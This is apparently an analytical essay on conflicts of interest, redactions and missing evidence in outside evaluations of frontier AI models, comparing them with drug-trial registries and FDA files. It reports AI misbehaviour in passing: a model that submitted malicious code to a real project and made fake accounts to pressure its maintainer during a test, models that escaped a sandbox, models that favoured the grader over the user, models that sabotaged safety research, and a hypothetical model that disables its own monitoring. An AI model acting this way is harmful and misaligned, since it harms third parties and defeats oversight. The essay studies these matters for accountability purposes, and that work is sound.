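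Companies had a right of silent exit: until they approved the release of non-public information about themselves, they could leave for any reason without the public being told. A company could therefore have read METR's private findings, disliked them and withdrawn. The published report names four participants, but the terms would have allowed a fifth to leave unnoticed. The right could also have affected what METR disclosed about the companies that stayed, because METR knew during those discussions that a dissatisfied company could leave without public embarrassment.

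Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction in the report only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it calls subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also had what it calls "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

METR says its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. These relationships influenced both the project's design, including the offer of silent exit, and smaller decisions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

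Dropping weak and marginal claims is ordinary editing, but it produces bias if flattering claims are held to a lower standard. If a draft contains ten weak claims that favour a company and ten that count against it, and the editor removes only the unfavourable ones, the result favours the company even though the editor has added nothing false. METR's description of dropping weak and marginal claims covers only unflattering ones.

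Avoiding comparisons between companies helps the one with the worst safety practices, which would otherwise have to explain itself, and denies credit to the one with the best. This doesn't favour developers in general, but it is a loss to readers, who may want to know which company is riskier as well as how risky the industry is.

The companies had less control than in some of METR's earlier work, as they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and responded to their comments with minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR regards the project as a step towards a replicable model for outside assessment, and it stands by its claims and conclusions despite the considerations it disclosed. It also says the project was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer standards for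 what companies must disclose. The terms of its later work have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic could veto the METR review but made no redactions.

These disclosures are the best direct evidence that dependence on access influences AI evaluations. They show that it affected the terms of a major assessment and some of the wording, but not that it changed METR's conclusions about risk. METR's assurance that its conclusions were unaffected is somewhat credible, because it had just volunteered information that made it look less independent. But METR is poorly placed to judge, since a researcher who has unconsciously softened a conclusion would also stand by it.

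Readers who trust METR less because of these disclosures should also lower their trust in evaluators that work under similar terms without disclosing them, because otherwise evaluators would have a reason not to disclose.

### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, has written a standard to deal with some of these problems, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under AEF-1, the company that provides the AI system should not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator should clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators also complete a checklist that covers specific conflicts, including whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. METR completed the checklist for the Frontier Risk Report.

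After Bak-Coleman criticised the forum's open letter in November, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, which did not reassure him. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a fictional evaluator who used to own shares in the company he is evaluating. His organisation's funder has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the company offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that he would lose the job and any future invitations if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favourable one and accepts the offer. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

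His clearest objection is that the employment question covers only the present. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".
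- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a report by the evaluator Transluce that assessed OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- A former OpenAI employee worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

Bak-Coleman's source for the job discussions is METR's disclosure section, so readers of that assessment could learn about them. AEF-1's general requirement to disclose conflicts arguably covers a pending job offer as well, but it lets evaluators decide what to disclose, and they have a reason to think their own conflicts are minor. A direct question about the past four years and any current job discussions would be easy to add. Because it would require only disclosure, evaluators would not have to exclude former employees of AI companies, whose expertise they may need.

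Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although it requires disclosure of a competitor's shareholding. He points to Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over the company. If the investment influenced Goodfire, it would more likely make Goodfire harsh on OpenAI than lenient.

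According to Bak-Coleman, the standard also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His November post showed how closely the organisations are connected. Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and then directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman says he is concerned about the structure, not any individual's intentions. According to PLOS Blogs, Graham and others made a similar point about medicine in 2024, arguing that financial influence on a field persists regardless of individual researchers' conflicts of interest. Disclosing donors' stakes would help readers judge that structure, but not how much it had changed any report.

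Evaluators' desire for future access is the hardest problem for a standard like AEF-1. Disclosure is useful when it separates people with a conflict of interest from people without one, but nearly every evaluator that tests unreleased models wants to be invited back, so almost all of them would give the same answer to a checklist question about it.

In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for more than disclosure. It wants developers to embed several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Evaluators would have full editorial control, and developers could use redactions only for a limited time and to protect specific interests such as security and privacy. The forum also wants evaluators to have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Having several evaluators work at once would make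 it harder for one to soften its findings unnoticed, unless the developer had chosen them all for their friendliness. The letter does not specifically mention the simplest form of retaliation, choosing another evaluator next time. The forum presents its conditions as a minimum and acknowledges that far more work is needed.

A different defence, proposed by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is for evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could check their judgment, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

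This would help most with the kind of bias METR described, where an evaluator softens its wording or leaves out a claim. It would help less with limits on access, because a reader can check the tests an evaluator ran but not the ones it could not run.

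## Evaluations without a public registry or a regulator's file

Medical researchers can estimate how many drug trials go unpublished because companies have to report their trials both to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, which keeps a file on every drug a company applies to sell. Outsiders have used both to check what journals print. AI evaluations have no equivalent of the registry and only fragments of an equivalent to the FDA's files.

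### What the two records contain

An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov lists the sponsor, the treatments, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, the measurement the sponsor chose in advance to judge the trial. US law requires sponsors to register most drug trials after the earliest phase within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. For many of these trials, sponsors must also post a results summary, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The summary has tables of outcomes and side effects but no individual patients' records.

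The FDA's file is much fuller. A company must send the agency its plans before testing a new drug on people in the United States, so the FDA learns of trials before their results are known. When the company applies to sell the drug, it submits full reports and patient-level data, and the FDA's statisticians run their own analyses. Most of the file stays confidential, but the FDA publishes its reviewers' assessments of the drugs it approves, which describe the trials and their results.

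### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used FDA reviews to check how faithfully journals had reported trials of 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. The researchers got some of the reviews through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

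For each trial, Turner and colleagues noted whether the FDA thought the drug had outperformed placebo on the primary outcome. They then searched for a journal article about the same trial and compared how it presented the result with the FDA's judgment.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
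| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74 (51%).

Unpublished trials explain about half of this gap. If all 51 articles had matched the FDA's verdicts, 37 (73%) would have been positive. Leaving out 23 trials therefore raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA raised it to 94%. Most of those 11 omitted the failed primary outcome and featured a more favorable measurement instead.

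The two problems need different remedies. A registry would reveal that 23 trials had no article, and it could show that an article had switched to a new outcome if the sponsor had registered the original one. But only someone with the results could see that the original outcome had failed.

The journal articles exaggerated the size of the benefit less than its consistency. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles, about a third larger than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. A typical patient on an antidepressant did better than about 66% of patients on placebo according to the articles, and better than about 62% according to the FDA's data. The inflation for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. All 12 drugs beat placebo in the FDA's data.

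The study measures how much a company's results can change between the regulator's file and the public record. It doesn't compare funders, because companies ran these trials to win approval for their own drugs. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies never submitted the missing trials to journals or journals rejected them.

### Later drugs, and a registry that sponsors often ignore

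Erick Turner led two follow-up studies that both found less distortion. Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012) compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 24 trials of eight antipsychotics. Four of the trials were unpublished, and the journals inflated the drugs' advantage by about 8%, which could be due to chance. Any figure borrowed from medicine would depend on which study it came from, since the same researchers, using much the same method, found 32% inflation for one class of psychiatric drug and 8% for another.

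Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) then repeated the antidepressant study with four newer drugs and 30 trials. The FDA judged half the trials positive, as it had with the older drugs. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials that were not positive, up from about 10% for the older drugs. The drugs' average advantage was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated it by 0.05, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs.

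The improvement fits Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect shrank after journals began to require registration. But the improvement was seen in only four drugs, and sponsors of the newer trials also knew that researchers had started to compare journal articles with the FDA's files. Under either explanation, companies reported more honestly once outsiders could check their reports.

The registry works even though sponsors often break its rules. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and on time or late for 64%. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The law allows daily fines of thousands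 of dollars, but the FDA had not imposed any when the study came out.

However, these researchers could calculate 41% only because the registry listed the other 59%. Outsiders can use a registry to see how much they are missing, even if sponsors ignore it most of the time.

### What the public record of AI evaluations can hide

The public has no list of the AI evaluations that have been started, so it cannot calculate what share of them had alarming results. A hypothetical example shows how far the published share can be from the true one.

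Suppose outside evaluators begin 20 evaluations in a year and five produce alarming results. Three of those five are never published, perhaps because the developer uses a right of silent exit or stops supplying access, while the other 17 are published in full. Readers would then see two alarming evaluations out of 17, or 12%, when the true share is five out of 20, or 25%. This gap can arise even if every published report is accurate and the evaluators behave well.

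A registry would limit how wrong readers could be, even though it would not reveal what the three missing evaluations had found. Readers would know that evaluators began 20 evaluations and that three had no result. If all three were reassuring, the true share of alarming results would be two out of 20, or 10%. If all three were alarming, it would be five out of 20, or 25%. Without a registry there is no such upper limit. Someone who sees two alarming reports out of 17 can't rule out that 13 others disappeared, and if all 13 were alarming, the true share would be 15 out of 30, or half.

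Missing evaluations mislead readers only when alarming ones are more likely to be missing than reassuring ones. If the three had ended because the evaluators ran out of staff, the published share would still be 25% on average. A registry that recorded why each evaluation ended would help tell these cases apart, although a developer could always give an innocent reason.

AI evaluations could also have a counterpart to the 11 antidepressant articles that contradicted the FDA. If one of the two surviving alarming reports were worded so gently that readers found it reassuring, the record would show one alarming report in 17, or 6%. A registry wouldn't reveal this, because the report exists. To catch it, someone would need the individual test runs, their scores and the threshold the evaluator set in advance.

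Drug trials are also easier to count. A trial has a start date, a plan and a group of patients, whereas an AI evaluator can run a test on three versions of a model in an afternoon. Listing every run would overwhelm readers, so it probably makes more sense to list each engagement between an evaluator and a developer once, with its start date and the models and questions involved. METR's list of fifteen published evaluations would be an adequate start if it also included evaluations that ended early.

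### The terms for embedded evaluators

Developers gave some evaluators much deeper access in late 2026, and a person inside a company can learn things a registry would never contain. Whether outsiders benefit depends on what the evaluator can publish.

Anthropic's terms with METR, announced in October, are the more generous on paper. *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (Dmytro Syzov, 2026) describes them for Ukrainian readers. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such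 as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can tell the public about the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, but it cannot reveal what they covered.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. This makes the arrangement look a little stronger than it is, because bank inspectors have a legal right to be there and a bank can't end their access.

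Anthropic doesn't publish all the information itself because some of it could help malicious users and some of it, such as figures on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are reasonable, but they leave the company to judge what is sensitive. The fixed categories limit that judgment by making it harder to call a finding confidential just because it is embarrassing.

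OpenAI signed up its four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes access under the pilot as much more restrictive than Sam Altman had promised.

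Each assessor has a different subject. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's controls. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, and sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

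Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are the most detailed. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and one on tests, internal use and detection. Both will list questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to check them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal.

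A separate rule bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and report that, or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

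The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees misremember things and a casual remark shouldn't become a published finding. But it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm evidence that it would often prefer to leave unconfirmed. The right to report a refusal reduces this problem, though a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to attest to something will not know whether it was trivial.

None of these terms creates a list of evaluations begun. The public knows about the pilots because both companies chose to announce them.

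### METR's acceleration assessment and its redactions

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what the public gains when an evaluator has deep access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

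METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to do the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

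Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which went beyond the fixed categories it announced in October, two months after the work began. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. The redactions removed most of the key evidence, and Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for withholding evidence here than in drug trials. A drug company can publish a trial's results without telling its rivals how to make the drug. In METR's assessment, the evidence and the trade secret are largely the same, because data showing why Anthropic is moving faster could help a competitor speed up too. Someone worried about a race between developers might even want the redactions.

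Readers still cannot check the redacted reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could print. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

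METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether any finding depended significantly on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and it says that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

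This substitute lets readers know that material is missing, roughly what kind it is, and that METR's conclusions rely on it. Readers of the antidepressant journals had no such warning. But METR's readers have to take its word for what the missing evidence supports, whereas Turner and colleagues could make their own comparison of the FDA's verdicts with the journals'. And a statement about redactions can only accompany a published report, so in the example of 20 evaluations it would help with the 17 that were published but not with the other three.

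A public document can also leave out evidence without redactions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, Anthropic had no specific redactions on which it wanted METR's comments. The risk report nonetheless relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

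By the August edition, METR had read both the public report and a private version. The consultant Markus Brinsa compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

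The public sentence matched the private estimate, so it was not misleading in the way the 11 antidepressant articles were. But "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests a comfortable distance from a threshold that the company thought it might already have crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without access to the private version, outsiders would have had only the company's public wording.

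That comparison is the closest anyone in AI has come to Turner's method, but it covers only one claim in one report. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. A subpoena would give lawmakers a regulator's file for one company at one time, and they would need a new subpoena for the next report.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The other way outsiders can learn about an unpublished test is through employees. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. According to Sinkewicz's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

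*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute over the firing of three people. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

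OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust their work depended on. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

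Both accounts could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to an auditor may still break a rule about which documents to hand over and how. Without more details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a careless breach or a frank conversation. OpenAI made METR one of its four assessors six weeks later, so the first fear expressed in the letter has not come true. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI narrowed METR's access, because outsiders don't know what access METR would otherwise have had.

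The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Wang thinks colleagues will conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. If they do, embedded evaluators will hear less, and the attestation rule will have fewer remarks to filter. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That was nearly true in October, though a few laws had begun to limit the companies' control.

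### What governments receive

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than most. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

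A summary is the developer's own account of its results, and an incident report covers something that has already gone wrong, but neither contains raw results. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests in which a model could disable its own monitoring, and the model does so in four. A summary might describe this as rare. An official with the 200 records could see that all four cases came from the longest tasks, which are most like real use.

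SB 53's incident rule would not help either. It counts it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but excludes tests designed to elicit this behaviour. The exclusion is reasonable because a developer that had to report every alarming test might run fewer of them. The law therefore requires developers to report incidents outside such tests but leaves bad test results to the summaries.

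New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. New York has already opened a register of developers, but it does not list their evaluations.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls this the first such requirement in any state. An auditor with full access could count a developer's evaluations, including the abandoned ones, and compare them with what the developer published. Whether auditors do this will depend on the scope of the audits. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own framework would not require it.

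The EU's rules come closest to creating a regulator's file. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, describes how to comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model around the time of its release. The report includes evaluation results, any available reports from independent outside evaluators, and a few randomly chosen samples of the inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents and evaluate models itself.

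The random samples are a good idea because a developer can't choose the most flattering ones, but a few samples can't show how often a rare failure happened. An evaluator who left halfway through may have no report to include, and a model that a company never sells in Europe may not need a file. The AI Office also keeps most of what it receives confidential, so an outside researcher could not use it as Turner and colleagues used the FDA's reviews.

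Federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Hiring an auditor does not by itself give the government any evidence.

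CAISI in the US and the UK's AI Security Institute are the bodies most likely to hold raw results, because they run their own tests under agreements with developers. A developer can't delete a finding it dislikes from a government laboratory's records, but it can decline to take part next time. No law requires either institute to list the tests it has begun or to publish what it found. They can publish results, however. In 2024, when CAISI had a different name, the two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

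Turner and colleagues got some of their FDA reviews through freedom-of-information requests. California's SB 53 rules out such requests for AI developers' incident reports and summaries of internal risk by exempting them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the public will get an annual report on the incidents with the companies' names removed.

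## Models that change between tests and notice being tested

Outsiders could use a registry to see how many evaluations had begun. To measure sponsorship bias, they would also need several evaluations of the same product, some with the developer's involvement and some without. This requirement is the third premise of the transfer argument. Drugs meet it easily because researchers can test the same molecule for decades. An AI developer may change a model without changing its name, and usually releases a successor within months.

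### What an evaluator is testing

A model's behaviour in a test depends partly on which snapshot, or fixed version, is tested. Developers save many snapshots during training and may keep adjusting the model after release, so evaluators often test a different snapshot from the one the public uses. The same snapshot also behaves differently under different system instructions, the text that a developer or customer puts before every conversation. These might tell the model to be a cautious tutor, or to work on code for hours without asking anyone. Safeguards can block answers that the model would otherwise give, and tools such as web search let it do things that it could otherwise only describe.

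A model's score also depends on its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model solved 41% of one set of puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. A less careful tester could have published the 82%, but ARC Prize kept it off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, and the unanswered puzzles were probably the hard ones.

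Five snapshots, three effort settings, safeguards on or off, and tools on or off make 60 versions of the same model, even before any changes to the system instructions.

An accident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows how much a single choice can matter. UK AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on, which was then normal for these tests, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the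 project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

With the internet off, the same snapshot could not have attacked a real maintainer. Either setting is legitimate. Testers turn safeguards off to learn what a model can do without them. Two honest evaluators who chose different settings could have written very different reports, and a reader might have attributed the difference to who paid for each evaluation.

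### Testing a late snapshot

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before the public can. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and testing the final model would not reveal a gap in those procedures, such as internal uses that go unmonitored. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

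Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face breach, which it says arose long before any test of a final version could have caught it. The timing supports Apollo, but the example gives less support to its case for embedding outsiders. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late May OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox, the sealed-off space for running tests, and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's own people already had the early access that Apollo wants. An outsider might have objected more forcefully or made the same mistake.

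There is better evidence that behaviour drifts during training. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over what the user asked for. An evaluator who saw only an early copy of such a model would be too reassured. Access throughout training would solve this, but evaluators may not get it. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports a complaint by Apollo's head of research that OpenAI reduced the scope of Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

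Results also go out of date after release. UK AISI recommends testing again when a developer makes a major update, connects a new tool, trains the model further for a special purpose or lets it accept longer inputs. Third parties can give an old model new abilities too, for example by building better software for running models as agents.

A result for one model also doesn't carry over to the next. UK AISI tested several Anthropic models for willingness to sabotage safety research and recorded rates of 7% for Mythos Preview, 3% for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7.

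All this makes results noisier and also gives developers room to influence them. Choosing which snapshot to share is a little like choosing the dose in a drug trial. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite research that found companies testing several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. They also cite criticism of companies that reported danger tests only with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. Their proposed standard would have every report state the exact version, the active safeguards and the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, much as medical journals already expect a trial report to state the dose.

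### How many evaluations a measurement would need

Suppose that people could agree on what counts as a favourable evaluation, and that half of all independent evaluations were favourable. If Cochrane's ratio of about 1.27 held for AI, then 63.5% of developer-linked evaluations would be favourable. The standard formula for the number of studies needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

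p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.635. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.482 ÷ 0.0182, or about 207 evaluations in each group and 414 in total.

The answer depends heavily on how often independent evaluations are favourable, because the same ratio produces a wider gap when that share is higher.

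| Independent evaluations that are favourable | Developer-linked ones, at a ratio of 1.27 | Evaluations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | about 700 |
| 50% | 63.5% | about 207 |
| 75% | 95% | about 45 |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI. If most evaluations are reassuring, as they may be while models cannot yet cause the worst harms, the last row is closer to the truth. But the ratio of 1.27 cannot hold if the share of reassuring evaluations is 80% or more, because 1.27 times 80% is over 100%.

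No model comes close to even the smallest of these figures. Even OpenAI's four outside assessors are looking at different questions. The Mythos 5 incident drew unusually close attention. UK AISI and Anthropic each investigated it, and METR is due to review the same transcripts.

If METR's twelve partnerships and three evaluations without a company were a fair comparison, the chance of detecting a bias of Cochrane's size would be about 7%, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. A null result would therefore be almost no evidence against such a bias.

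A researcher could pool evaluations of many models. At four evaluations per model, 414 evaluations would take more than a hundred models, and half of the evaluations would have to come from people working without the developer's help. Pooling also has a problem familiar from drug research, because if the developers that invite evaluators in also build safer models, evaluations of their models will look better even without bias.

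A small sample can still rule out a very large effect. If developer links raised the share of favourable results from 50% to 90%, about 17 evaluations in each group would be enough to show it. But that bias would be far larger than the average in drug trials, and nobody has even 17 independent evaluations of comparable models.

### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath benchmark

One case from 2025 looks at first like sponsorship bias. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems written for testing AI. The previous best score was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. It soon emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

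Epoch AI, the research institute that made FrontierMath, described its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would see only the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them more.

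OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). OpenAI's figure was two and a half times Epoch's, a much bigger ratio than Cochrane's.

But the two tests differed in other ways besides who ran them. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version. It told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, with less computing power for each answer. The number of problems in FrontierMath had also changed. Any of these differences could have lowered the score.

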